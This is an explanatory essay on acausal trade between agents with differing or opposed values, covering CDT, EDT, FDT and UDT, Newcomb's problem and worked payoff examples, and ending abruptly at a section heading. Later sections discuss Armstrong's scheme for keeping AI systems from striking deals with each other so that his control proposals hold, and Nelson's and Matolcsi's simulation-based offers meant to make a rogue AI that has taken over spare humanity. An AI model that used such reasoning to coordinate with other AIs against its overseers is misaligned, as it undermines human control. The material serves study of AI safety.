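# Acausal trade between agents with opposed values

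## What it means to trade without contact

Acausal trade is a deal between agents that cannot communicate or affect each other. Each side does something the other values because it predicts that the other is doing the same. Neither ever finds out whether the other kept its part. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Acausal trade* calls it a speculative form of cooperation. The label is fair, since the case for acausal trade rests on arguments from decision theory, which studies how a rational agent ought to choose, and game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose.

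Two agents live in regions of the universe so far apart that no light will ever pass between them. Agent G wants gardens to exist, no matter where, and agent S wants the same for statues. G's region is stony, so it could plant 10 gardens or carve 100 statues. S's region has good soil, so it could plant 100 gardens or carve 10 statues. Each gets 10 of what it wants if both work for their own goals, and 100 if each works for the other's. But if S plants its 100 gardens and G plants its own 10 anyway, G gets 110 and S gets nothing, and G faces no legal penalty, loss of reputation or revenge. So G has a reason to carve statues only if it may treat S's choice as depending on its own, and decision theorists disagree about when an agent may do that.

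### Utility functions and Newcomb's problem

An agent's terminal values are the things it wants for their own sake. G might accept money if someone offered it, but only for the gardens the money would buy; the gardens are terminal and the money is not. Decision theorists write terminal values down as a utility function, which assigns a number to every way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure what an act will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the expected utility of an act roughly like this:

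EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. U(o) is the utility of o, and P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability that o comes about in the hypothetical case where the agent, having observed x, does a. The main theories of rational choice can all accept this formula, but they disagree about how to interpret the arrow, which depends on what else the agent should imagine changing when it imagines doing a.

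Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969, brings the disagreement out. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor with a good record has already made her forecast: she put the million in box B if she expected the agent to leave box A behind, and otherwise she left box B empty. She has gone, and the contents will not change. (The dollars stand for utility, so a second thousand is worth as much as the first.)

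Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent picks the act whose effects are best. Nothing the agent does now can affect what is in box B. If p is the probability that box B is full, taking it alone has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. This is true whatever p is, so the CDT agent takes both. The predictor will typically have foreseen this and left box B empty, so the agent leaves with $1,000.

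Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent picks the act that would be the best news about the world. Suppose the predictor is right with probability r, whichever choice the agent makes. Then:

- taking only box B is worth r × $1,000,000;
- taking both is worth (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking one box has the higher expected payoff when (2r − 1) × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, where r is the predictor's accuracy. This holds whenever r is above 0.5005, which is hardly better than a coin flip. At 99% accuracy, taking one box yields $990,000 on average, and taking both yields $11,000. Spencer calls the set-up fantastical in *Newcomb's Problem*, but adds that realistic versions might arise in monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas.

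Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that leads to the best outcome, taking into account everything that depends on that output, including other people's predictions. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's procedure. When the FDT agent imagines taking both boxes, it therefore also imagines that the model produced "both boxes" and that box B is probably empty. It calculates the same expected payoffs as the EDT agent and takes one box.

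### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

In the next case, a second agent takes the predictor's place. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both know that they reason the same way from the same considerations.

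The CDT agent defects because her choice has no effect on her twin's, and defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. Her twin defects too, and they get $1,000 each. The EDT agent cooperates because her cooperating would be strong evidence that her twin had cooperated too. The FDT agent also cooperates, but for a different reason. She and her twin run the same procedure, so its output determines both choices, and she prefers the outcome where both cooperate to the one where both defect. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem.

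EDT and FDT differ when two things are correlated but neither depends on the other. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, so smokers die of cancer more often. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the standard reading, the EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that she will get cancer, even though refraining does nothing to prevent it. CDT and FDT agents smoke. Some defenders of EDT deny that their theory gives this advice. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is badly confused, but they use it to show that the lesion, unlike the predictor's forecast, does not depend on what the agent will choose.

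They call the relation between forecast and choice subjunctive dependence. Two events are related in this way when both depend on the output of the same computation, or of closely related ones. If a working calculator in Paris gives 7336 for 6288 + 1048, then a working calculator in Tokyo will too, though no signal passes between them. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green. Subjunctive dependence comes in degrees, so a faulty calculator or a rough model of the agent weakens it without removing it.

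Two calculators can agree without a common cause, such as the history that calculators on Earth share. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on different sides of the universe, one built by humans and one by aliens who discovered arithmetic for themselves. Their outputs would still agree. Acausal trade needs this kind of dependence because the traders may have no history in common.

FDT has a difficulty that its inventors acknowledge. To evaluate an option it will not take, the agent has to suppose that a fixed mathematical procedure gives a different output from its actual one, which is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Nobody has a general method for reasoning from such suppositions, or for inferring from evidence which things in the world depend on which computations. Yudkowsky and Soares call this second problem perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. For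 programs that can read each other's code, the question is at least precise enough for mathematical proof.

### Acts and policies

So far the agent has chosen an act, but in some problems it matters whether the agent instead chooses a policy, meaning a rule that assigns an act to everything it might observe. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B only if she expects the agent to leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. If the agent sees the million, CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, since the money is in plain view. The FDT agent still leaves the $1,000 in box A. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, agents who are disposed to leave it average about $990,000, while agents who are disposed to take it average about $11,000 because they seldom see a full box B. These averages have not persuaded critics such as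 the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who maintains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that taking both boxes is the rational choice even though those who do so mostly end up poorer.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the online forum LessWrong, Wei Dai worked through a starker case. An agent has $100, and a fair coin is tossed. On heads, a reliable predictor called Omega asks for the $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money. But before the toss, if Omega's prediction is perfect, a policy of paying leaves the agent with an average of $5,050 (either nothing or $10,100), while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way.

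Dai's proposal became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT. A UDT agent follows the policy that looks best before it takes any observation into account, so here it pays. CDT and EDT agents refuse once they face the demand, although the LessWrong wiki's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. Dai's 2009 version chose an output for the input the agent had received. In 2010 he revised it to choose among whole policies. McAllister's *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011) describes the revised version as an algorithm that computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, selects the best one, and only then reads the input and returns the output that the mapping gives for it. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that ranks policies. Logical decision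 theory (LDT) is the family name for FDT, UDT and their relatives.

The distinction matters for trade because a trader may learn, before its turn comes, that it has nothing to gain from the other. G might find out, for example, that its own region suits gardens perfectly well. If G judges each act by what it now knows, it drops the deal. If it follows a policy it picked before it knew which kind of region it would get, it may have reason to carve the statues anyway.

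### The trade, step by step

With these pieces in place, the exchange between G and S runs as follows.

1. G works out how probable it is that an agent like S exists, what such an agent would want and what it could do. G need not have met S or have any direct sign of it.
2. G models how S makes decisions. Fox (2012), in *Acausal trade*, the LessWrong wiki entry on the subject, considers several ways of doing this, among them knowing the other agent's mental architecture and simulating its actions.
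3. From the model, G estimates how likely S is to plant gardens if G carves statues, and how likely S is to plant them if G does not. S meanwhile makes the same two estimates about G.
4. G carves the statues if the difference between its two estimates is large enough to make carving worth the cost. S plants the gardens on the matching condition.
5. Nothing further passes between them, and G never sees a single one of the gardens it bought.

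Let p be the chance that S plants the gardens if G carves, and q the chance that S plants them if G does not. Carving brings G an expected 100p gardens, while working for itself brings G its own 10 plus an expected 100q, so carving is better when p − q is more than 0.1. This gap is the other side's responsiveness. In Newcomb's problem, the prize is a thousand times the amount given up, so a gap of 0.001 is enough, which is equivalent to the 50.05% threshold.

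The theories differ in how they calculate the gap. For a CDT agent, the gap is always zero without contact, so a CDT agent never trades acausally. An EDT agent includes any correlation between the two choices. An FDT agent includes only the part that comes from subjunctive dependence.

If S has modelled G well, it has already allowed for the chance that G will back out after S commits itself, because backing out is also one of G's decisions. The safety of the deal therefore depends on how accurate the models are.

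FDT agents are not friendly to one another or cooperative on principle, though people who meet these ideas often conclude that they are. Unconditional generosity gives an FDT agent little reason to give anything in return. Suppose someone fills Newcomb's boxes without predicting the agent's choice, so that the contents have nothing to do with it. An FDT agent takes both boxes, because she leaves money behind only when doing so goes with a fuller box. Similarly, if S were certain to plant 100 gardens whatever G did, p and q would both be 1. G would compare 100 gardens with carving to 110 without, and carve nothing.

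### Where the idea came from

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperating without contact in a June 1983 *Scientific American* column. He had invited twenty friends to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against each other without consulting one another (Hofstadter 1985, *Metamagical Themas*). Each would get $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected. Two children who divide 507 by 13 in different parts of the country will both get 39, and Hofstadter thought that reasoning should likewise lead all his players to the same answer. They therefore need only ask which shared answer pays better. He held that this is true even if the other players' choices are already in sealed envelopes. He called players who reason this way, and who rely on the others to do so too, superrational. Fourteen of his friends defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got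 $15 each, so the experiment gave little support to the idea that clever people reason their way to the same answer.

Philosophers were reaching similar conclusions. Leslie (1991) imagined a perfect double in another half of the universe, beyond his causal influence. He wrote that he need only throw a stone at the right spot here to have a bird killed there, and he called this "quasi-causing" the double's act. In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) connected the prisoner's dilemma to Newcomb's problem and defended acting for the sake of things one's act does not cause. From 2009 the discussion moved largely to LessWrong, where Dai and others developed the updateless theories. Joshua Fox's wiki entry on acausal trade dates from March 2012.

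Hofstadter's players all faced the same choice and wanted money for themselves, so each could infer the others' answers from their own. Acausal trade requires less similarity, since G and S want different things and will do different things if the deal goes through. They would have to share a more abstract piece of reasoning, something like "work for the other's goal if the other would then work for mine", and each would have to expect the other to reach it despite having opposed values.

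## The case that agents with different goals can gain from such deals

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, assumes such shared reasoning in an example from *Acausal trade barriers*. Two agents, Clippy and Stapley, have no contact. Clippy values only paperclips, and Stapley values only staples. Each can defect, by making 1 of the item it values, or cooperate, by making 10 of the item the other values. Both know all this, and they are identical apart from their locations and goals, so Armstrong assumes they will choose alike. Each gets 10 of the item it values if both cooperate but only 1 if both defect, so they cooperate.

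Agents that are less alike can use the same test as G and S. If p and q are now the chances that Stapley cooperates when Clippy cooperates and when Clippy defects, cooperating pays Clippy when

10p > 1 + 10q,

so Stapley's responsiveness must again be above 0.1. In general, an agent that gives up c in the hope of getting b needs a responsiveness above c/b.

Cooperating can be Clippy's better choice even when Stapley probably will not cooperate. If Stapley's chance of cooperating is 0.15 when Clippy cooperates (p) and 0.02 when Clippy defects (q), Clippy expects 1.5 paperclips from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting, so it should cooperate. If p is 0.95 and q is 0.90, Clippy should defect, since it expects 9.5 paperclips from cooperating and 10 from defecting.

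Clippy and Stapley reason alike but have different goals, and the case for such deals depends on that combination being common. Oesterheld (2017) argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that it is common. A decision theory is a method for pursuing whatever goals an agent has, and nothing in EDT or FDT favours one goal over another. He gives the example of sadists in a prisoner's dilemma where the payoff is time to torture someone, who have the same reason to cooperate with each other as players who want money. If the universe is large enough to hold a vast number of civilisations, some will contain agents who reason about these problems much as humans do but have different goals. Oesterheld allows that agents' values may be correlated with how they make decisions to some extent, but he doubts that the correlation is strong enough to matter much.

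Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats this kind of cooperation as a special case of acausal trade in which agents rely on their similarity instead of simulating each other in detail. He thinks humans might be able to cooperate this way, but that trade through mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems.

Oesterheld also considers trade among many agents. Suppose n agents make perfectly correlated choices, and each can produce either a benefit of size B for itself or a benefit of size H for each of k others, picked at random. If all of them help others, each agent has a k/n chance of benefiting from each of the n choices, so it expects kH in total. Helping is therefore better when kH > B, regardless of n. Elsewhere he points out that if cooperating makes each of a billion agents 1% more likely to cooperate, it brings ten million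 extra cooperators. But if each act helps only one agent, the help from those ten million is spread across a billion agents, and H must still be more than 100 times B. A larger population reduces the H required only if a single act serves many different goals at once.

### Where the gains come from

Different goals alone are not enough to make trade worthwhile. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples. They rule separate universes, use the same decision procedure, and have a hundred tons of steel each. A ton of steel makes as many of one item as of the other. For every ton the queen turns into staples, she gives up as many paperclips as she could hope to get back from the king, so they gain nothing by trading, however well they predict each other. If each also got more efficient with practice, making some of both items would leave both rulers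 worse off than making only their own.

Clippy and Stapley can trade because each is ten times better at making the other's item. Oesterheld expects such imbalances to be the normal case, since most resources suit some goals better than others. One common source is diminishing returns. He describes an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. Further effort toward her own goal would gain her 1 unit, while the same effort spent on art, science and happy lives would be worth 100 to agents elsewhere. An art lover somewhere else is in the opposite position, surrounded by interesting things and neglected suffering. With a ratio of 1 to 100, a responsiveness of just over 0.01 is enough to make the trade worthwhile.

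Treutlein adapts a case from Armstrong in which the agents can gain without such a difference in surroundings. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit that either agent spends on Alice's goal is worth 1 to her. Bob's goal gets harder to advance in a region the further it has already come there, and producing x units of value for him in a region takes ½x² units of the resource. If both work for themselves, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10 (about 3.16). If Alice instead spends 2 of her units on Bob's goal and Bob spends 3 of his on hers, Alice gets 8 + 3 = 11 and Bob gets 2 from each region, for a total of 4. Bob gains even though his goal now receives 4 units of the resource instead of 5, because the early gains, which take the least resource, are available in both regions and he could reach only one of them alone.

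### Which values are easy to trade with

*Acausal trade: different utilities, different trades* (Armstrong, 2017) describes which features of a goal help or hinder a deal. The most helpful is independence, meaning that one goal can advance with almost no loss to the other. If one agent likes staples and another likes green objects, both can make green staples and give up little. Two goals can each be independent of a third and still conflict with each other. Liking staples is independent of liking green objects and of liking blue ones, but an agent that likes green and an agent that likes blue compete for the same surfaces.

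Popularity also helps a goal, because more agents are ready to give something in return for help with it. In Treutlein's model, an agent weighs the help it expects from other types of agent by how common it believes those types are. It weighs what it gives up to help them by how common its own type is, since all agents of its type will give up the same. Suppose the universe contains only agents like Clippy and agents like Stapley, all choosing alike and producing at Armstrong's rates of 1 and 10. If 80% are Clippies, there are 0.8 paperclips per agent without the deal and 2 with it, so the Clippies gain, and the Stapleys, being rarer, gain far more. If 95% are Clippies, the Stapleys are too few to offer enough in return. There are then 0.95 paperclips per agent without the deal and 0.5 with it, so the Clippies should refuse. At these rates, the full exchange suits both sides only while neither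 type is more than ten times as common as the other.

Doubt about whether the other side exists has a similar effect, and the gain can fall faster than the probability that it exists. Suppose each of two agents can raise the other's utility by x by giving up ½x² of its own. If both certainly exist, each raises the other's utility by 1, gives up ½ and ends up ½ ahead. If each gives the other only a 50% chance of existing, each stops at x = ½, because beyond that point a further unit of help takes more from the helper than the half unit it can expect in return. Each then gives up 1/8, expects to receive 1/4 and ends up 1/8 ahead. Halving the probability has cut the gain to a quarter, which Armstrong calls the double decrease. Treutlein finds roughly the same pattern in his model when the returns to resources follow a square root, and a slower decline when they are logarithmic.

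Agents with simple goals are easier to trade with than agents with complicated ones, because each trader has to work out what the other wants without ever meeting it. Guessing wrong is a serious worry when the goals are like those of humans. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, meaning that leaving out even one component could ruin the result. His example is a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, and so might replay a single perfect experience forever. If distant agents' values are equally fragile, acting on a well-meant guess at them could produce nothing of value.

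Oesterheld replies that a trader does not have to guess any particular civilisation's values exactly. If the values of evolved agents fall within a fairly compact range, a guess that misses one civilisation's values will probably be close to another's, so a different potential partner benefits. If the values instead form small, widely separated clusters, near misses are wasted. Nobody knows which is the case. Oesterheld also thinks Yudkowsky overstates the fragility of value, since a world of repetitive happiness still seems to him far better than a world of suffering.

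Even a goal that is easy to understand can be impossible to serve from a distance. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants a network with as many named nodes as possible, where every node stores the name of every other. A nearby agent could help by adding nodes. Building a second network in another part of the universe would not help, because its nodes would not store the names of those in the first.

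### Totals, averages and values that stay at home

How easy an agent is to trade with depends largely on how it combines the value of what happens in different places. An agent that cares about a total, such as the total number of paperclips, is the easiest to trade with, because every extra paperclip counts the same wherever it is and however many others have made. Such an agent is also indifferent between one trader that will certainly help it and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand such traders. Treutlein calls a utility function additively separable when it is a sum of separate contributions from each agent, and many of his results assume this.

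Armstrong thinks values that concern an average are almost impossible to trade with. Suppose an agent wants the average happiness of all beings to be high. A distant partner that creates a moderately happy population raises the average if everyone else is miserable but lowers it if everyone else is delighted, and the partner cannot find out which is the case. Goals with diminishing returns across the whole universe fall between totals and averages. Oesterheld's example is an agent that wants the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, to have a proof somewhere. A second proof adds nothing, so the value of working on one depends on whether somebody else already has. Bob's goal did not raise this difficulty, because his returns diminished separately in each region.

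Some agents cannot gain from such deals because distant partners can't affect anything they care about. Oesterheld imagines a species called the Namuhs, who think a great deal about cooperation without contact but care only about other Namuhs, who can exist only under slightly different laws of physics. Humans can do nothing for them. Many actual people may have a milder form of this limitation. Oesterheld notes that most would rescue a child from a nearby pond but give little to distant charities. An agent that cares only about its own surroundings gains nothing from gardens on the far side of the universe, and neither does one that cares only about its own acts or states of mind.

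Armstrong shows that a small change to the goal can turn a willing trader into one of these. Let X be the event that switches Clippy on, which is almost certain to happen. Replace Clippy's utility p, the number of paperclips, with

p′ = p − E(p | ¬X),

where the subtracted term is the number of paperclips to expect if Clippy never comes into operation. If both agents cooperate, there are 10 paperclips. But Stapley has no way of knowing whether Clippy is running, so it would have made those 10 anyway, and p′ is about 0. If both defect, there is 1 paperclip, which would not exist without Clippy, and p′ is 1. With the matching change to Stapley's utility, both now defect. Armstrong was looking for a way to stop AI systems from striking deals with each other, because several of his proposals for controlling them need the systems to be antagonists. The modified Clippy reasons about Stapley exactly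 as well as before. It has stopped wanting what Stapley can supply.

### When values are opposed

Clippy and Stapley compete for resources, but neither minds the other's success in itself, so a staple on the far side of the universe does Clippy no harm. Armstrong says that a utility has a negative side if someone can lower it by acting in a causally disconnected place. A utility that counts paperclips has no negative side, since the worst a distant agent can do is make none. The utility of an agent that wants little suffering, or few green objects, does have one, because others can create them where the agent cannot reach. Armstrong adds that only utilities with a negative side are open to extortion.

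Armstrong calls two utilities U and V opposed if each agent would rather its trading partner maximised nothing than maximised a mixture of the two, aU + bV. At least one of the utilities must then have a negative side. His examples are an agent that wants more green paired with one that wants less, and an agent that values human flourishing paired with one that values human suffering. When values are opposed, he expects that an agent may simply offer not to pursue the goal the other dislikes.

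At the extreme, one agent's utility is the exact negative of the other's (V = −U), and the two have nothing to trade. (A weighted mixture of their goals is then just a scaled-down version of one side's goal, or zero if the weights are equal, so the definition of opposed values fits this case only loosely.) Suppose M wants as many green stones as possible, anywhere, and L wants as few as possible. If M leaves 5 stones unpainted and L paints 5 green in return, the number of green stones stays the same and neither agent gains. If L paints 6, there is one more green stone, which is a gain for M and an equal loss for L.

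The same is true of any deal they could make. If a deal moves the world from outcome d to outcome x, M's gain is U(x) − U(d), and L's gain is

V(x) − V(d) = −[U(x) − U(d)].

If one agent's utility is U and L's is −U, any deal that benefits one agent harms the other. Rescaling L's utility, say to V = −3U, changes the size of its loss but not the sign. Gambling over outcomes does not help either, as long as the two agents agree about the probabilities, because the expected value of −U is minus the expected value of U. Predicting the other agent perfectly would remove the risk that it breaks a deal, but there is still no deal that would benefit both.

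However, agents who disagree bitterly about one thing usually share an interest in something else, so they are not completely opposed. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes two colleagues, Rebecca, who is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher, who is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The donations would largely cancel out, and both colleagues also think well of the charity Oxfam, so they agree to send it the $2,000 instead. Such a deal can still work if they disagree about some of the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each expects the two campaign donations to amount to a net $500 for their own side. The swap is still worth making if each values a dollar to Oxfam at more than a quarter of a dollar to their own campaign.

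Rebecca and Christopher can talk to each other and check the receipts. Suppose instead that they could not communicate, and that the two campaigns were equally effective. Let k be what a dollar to Oxfam is worth to Rebecca, as a fraction of a dollar to her own campaign, and let r be Christopher's responsiveness. By switching she loses 1 for each dollar and gains k. If Christopher switches as well, she gains another 1 + k, because his dollar no longer works against her and does some good at Oxfam. Switching pays her when k + r(1 + k) > 1, or

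r > (1 − k) / (1 + k).

If Oxfam is half as valuable to her as the campaign, r must be above 1/3. If it is a quarter as valuable, r must be above 0.6. If she sees no value in Oxfam, the two campaigners are exact opposites again, and r must be above 1, which is impossible even for perfect copies. So the less opponents have in common outside their quarrel, the more closely their choices must depend on each other for a truce to be worthwhile.

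### Paying an agent to leave something undone

Another of Ord's cases is closer to the trades Armstrong expects between opposed agents, because one person agrees to abstain from something. Victoria wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, and he eats meat because it is slightly more convenient. But he does care about global poverty, so Victoria offers to give 1% of her income to fight it if he becomes a vegetarian, and he accepts. Paul gives up something that matters little to him and a lot to her, and in return he gets something he wants more.

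Agents that never meet can make the same bargain. Suppose the first agent values staples and slightly likes green, so that painting its latest batch of staples green is worth as much to it as 1 extra staple. The second agent values paperclips and dislikes green staples, wherever they are. Painting the batch would be as bad for the second agent as losing 3 paperclips. In its own part of the universe, the second agent can make staples by giving up one paperclip for each.

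If no payment were possible, the actor would paint, for a gain of 1, and the payer would be 3 worse off. Suppose the payer makes some number of staples, x, and the actor leaves the batch unpainted. The actor is better off if x is more than 1. The payer is better off if x is less than 3. Any price between 1 and 3 staples therefore improves things for both, and how they would settle on one price is a problem for bargaining theory. At a price of 2 staples, there are four possible outcomes:

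| | Actor's result, in staples | Payer's result, in paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Actor paints, payer makes nothing | +1 | −3 |
| Actor abstains, payer makes 2 staples | +2 | −2 |
| Actor paints, payer makes 2 staples | +3 | −5 |
| Actor abstains, payer makes nothing | 0 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Regardless of what the other does, the actor gets 1 more by painting and the payer gets 2 more by making no staples. Two CDT agents would therefore end up in the first row. Agents whose choices depend on each other closely enough can reach the second row, which both prefer.

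How responsive the agents must be to each other depends on the size of the payment. With a payment of x staples, the actor needs the payer's responsiveness to be above 1/x, and the payer needs the actor's to be above x/3. At 2 staples, these thresholds are 0.5 and about 0.67. They are much higher than the 0.1 that was enough for Clippy and Stapley, because the actor now gains only twice what it gives up, and the payer only one and a half times. If both agents have a responsiveness of r, they can agree on payments between 1/r and 3r. Only perfect predictors can use the full range from 1 to 3, and no payment works once r falls to about 0.58.

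Both limits on the price come from comparing the deal with what would happen without it. Armstrong's *Acausal trade: full decision algorithms* describes agents that join a trade only if they can see an actual gain for themselves. For them, not trading is the disagreement point, the outcome a bargaining theory assumes if the parties fail to agree. The lower limit in the example is 1 staple because painting is worth 1 staple to the actor. If the actor did not care about green, the lower limit would be zero, and any payment would seem to be enough.

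## The claim that an agent can be paid not to do what it does not care about

Suppose, then, that the agent with the staples does not care at all whether its latest batch comes out green or plain. The other agent still counts a green batch as a loss of 3 paperclips, and can still make staples by giving up one paperclip for each. The two seem able to strike a bargain for a hundredth of a staple, or even a thousandth. The actor (the agent that can paint or refrain) would leave the batch alone, and the payer (the agent that wants it left alone) would avoid the loss of 3 paperclips.

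The argument has four premises:

1. The actor is indifferent. Its utility function assigns the same number to the world where it paints and the world where it doesn't.
2. The payer loses if the actor paints, even though it can neither see the staples nor reach them.
3. The payer can produce something the actor values, and can do so for less than the painting would cost it.
4. Each predicts the other well enough that the payment depends on the abstention and the abstention on the payment.

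The actor loses nothing by abstaining, so any payment leaves it better off, and the payer gains as long as the payment is smaller than the loss it prevents. A very small payment should therefore be enough.

The fourth premise depends on decision theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus* explains that when an FDT agent imagines choosing differently, it imagines every instance of its decision algorithm choosing differently too. A payer's accurate model of the actor is such an instance, so an FDT actor that considers abstaining in return for payment also considers a payer who foresees this and pays. A CDT actor sees no such connection. It has no reason to refuse the deal, because it loses nothing by abstaining, but no reason to keep it either, so it does whatever it would have done without the deal.

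### Earlier versions of the argument

It is unclear who first made the claim in this general form. Several people may have reached it separately, because it follows directly from FDT and the ordinary logic of exchange. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces the most similar early arguments, which are about AI, to a proposal that Rolf Nelson made on the SL4 mailing list in 2007. Nelson imagined a rogue AI that wants only to finish a long calculation and is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, killing everyone as a side effect. Before any such AI existed, people could publicly promise that, if the future went well, they would run a copy of it, let the copy finish its calculation if it spared humanity, and switch it off if it did not. A rogue AI that had read the promise could not tell whether it was the original or the copy,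 so it would have a reason to spare people it cared nothing about.

Matolcsi's version relies more on reward. A civilisation that has built an AI that shares its values runs simulations of societies whose AI has just taken over. Any simulated AI that leaves the humans on its planet alone gets ten real planets. He regards this as equivalent to an acausal trade between worlds where humans keep control and worlds where they lose it, and says he had not seen anyone write it down as a concrete proposal.

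Nelson's *Things that could go wrong* (2007) lists ways his own scheme might fail, several of which apply to the premises above. An AI's goals might refer explicitly to things outside any simulation, so that nothing the simulators gave it would count as payment. Its builders might have programmed it to assume that its world is real, so it would never consider the offer. It might also have a goal of not being manipulated by reward or punishment, even where giving way would serve its other goals. An agent like that can be indifferent to an action and still object to being paid to forgo it, so the first premise has to require indifference to the deal as well as to the action. Nelson thought the scheme had a small chance of success but was worth trying, given the stakes.

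The second and third premises can fail together, depending on what the payer values. Matolcsi's trade gives up ten planets in one world to save one in another. He concedes that this is a bad trade for a total utilitarian, who counts value in proportion to the resources that produce it. It suits people who care much more about the survival of the humans on Earth than about what they could do with ten more planets.

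### What the payer would pay

The four premises leave out what the actor would have done without the deal. Let d be the probability that it would have painted, which is its default. With no payment, the payer expects to lose 3d paperclips. If it makes t staples and the actor is then certain to abstain, it loses t. Its gain from the deal is

3d − t,

so it should pay at most 3d. An actor that was bound to paint can get up to 3 staples. An actor that would have tossed a coin can get up to 1.5. If the actor would never have painted, the payer should make no staples at all.

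The actor may also fail to keep its part. Suppose it abstains with probability a if the payer pays, and with its default probability of 1 − d if the payer does not. The payer's gain is then

3(a − (1 − d)) − t.

The difference a − (1 − d) is the actor's responsiveness, the same kind of gap that determined whether G should carve statues. Since a is at most 1, the responsiveness is at most d. A payment therefore cannot prevent more painting than would have happened without it, however well the two agents predict each other.

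| Chance of painting by default (d) | Most the payer would give for certain abstention | Most it would give for 90% abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 staples | 2.7 staples |
| 0.5 | 1.5 staples | 1.2 staples |
| 0.2 | 0.6 staples | 0.3 staples |
| 0.1 | 0.3 staples | nothing |

Unreliability lowers the limit by 0.3 staples in every row. That hardly matters if the actor was certain to paint, but it removes the whole gain if the actor would have painted only one time in ten.

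These figures assume that an actor goes back to its default whenever the payer does not pay. An actor that predicts badly might abstain, expecting staples it never receives. The payer would then get some abstention without paying and would have less reason to pay.

The payment is therefore for a change in the actor's behaviour, and an actor that would have abstained anyway has no such change to offer. One comment on the LessWrong post *Who's afraid of acausal trades* includes this in the definition of trade, since each party does something it would not do without the other. In Ord's example, if Paul had been about to give up meat for his health, Victoria's 1% would have gone to fighting poverty without sparing any animals.

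A distant payer may not be able to tell which actors would have abstained anyway. Armstrong stresses in *Acausal trade: being unusual* that causally disconnected agents know one another only statistically, and that an unusual agent cannot tell the others about itself. Suppose stopping an actor that would certainly paint is worth 3 staples to the payer. If half of all indifferent actors never paint, four in ten toss a coin and one in ten always paint, the average probability of painting is 0.3, so the payer should offer each actor at most 0.9 staples. Actors that would never have painted then gain as much from the offer as the rest, and those that always paint also get at most 0.9 staples, although stopping each of them is worth 3.

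### What the actor needs

Let s be the payer's responsiveness, meaning how much more likely it is to pay if the actor abstains than if the actor paints. Let c be what the actor gives up by abstaining, and m what it spends on working out who the payer is, what it wants and how it decides, all measured in staples. The deal is worth the actor's while if

s × t > m + c.

An indifferent actor has a c of zero. If modelling the payer also took no resources, any positive payment and any positive responsiveness from the payer would be enough. This condition is much easier to meet than the one in the earlier version of the example, where the actor slightly liked green and needed the payer's responsiveness to be above 0.5 for a payment of 2 staples. The actor is also no longer tempted to cheat, since it gains nothing by painting. The payer now faces nearly all the difficulty, since it gives up real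 paperclips and needs the actor's responsiveness to be above t/3.

But modelling probably uses resources, because an agent is indifferent about countless choices and has to work out which of them matter to somebody who would pay. If m is 0.1 staples and s is 0.5, the price must be above 0.2 staples, so a thousandth of a staple is too little. The payer will give that much only if 3d is above 0.2, so there is no deal with an actor whose chance of painting when unpaid is below 1 in 15. If a paid actor abstains only 90% of the time, that chance must be above 1 in 6. The payer's own modelling narrows the range further.

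The resources this takes depend on how much the agents need to know. Fox suggests it may be enough for each to know, with some probability, that the other is a powerful optimiser with a certain utility function and a use for resources. Andrew Critch argues in *Acausal normalcy* that simulation is an inefficient way to reach an agreement. If each agent simulates the other, each simulation has to contain a further simulation, and the nesting may never end. An argument or formal proof about the other agent can avoid this, and so needs much less computing. If he is right, m could be small, though not zero, for agents that are good at such reasoning.

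### How an indifferent agent breaks ties

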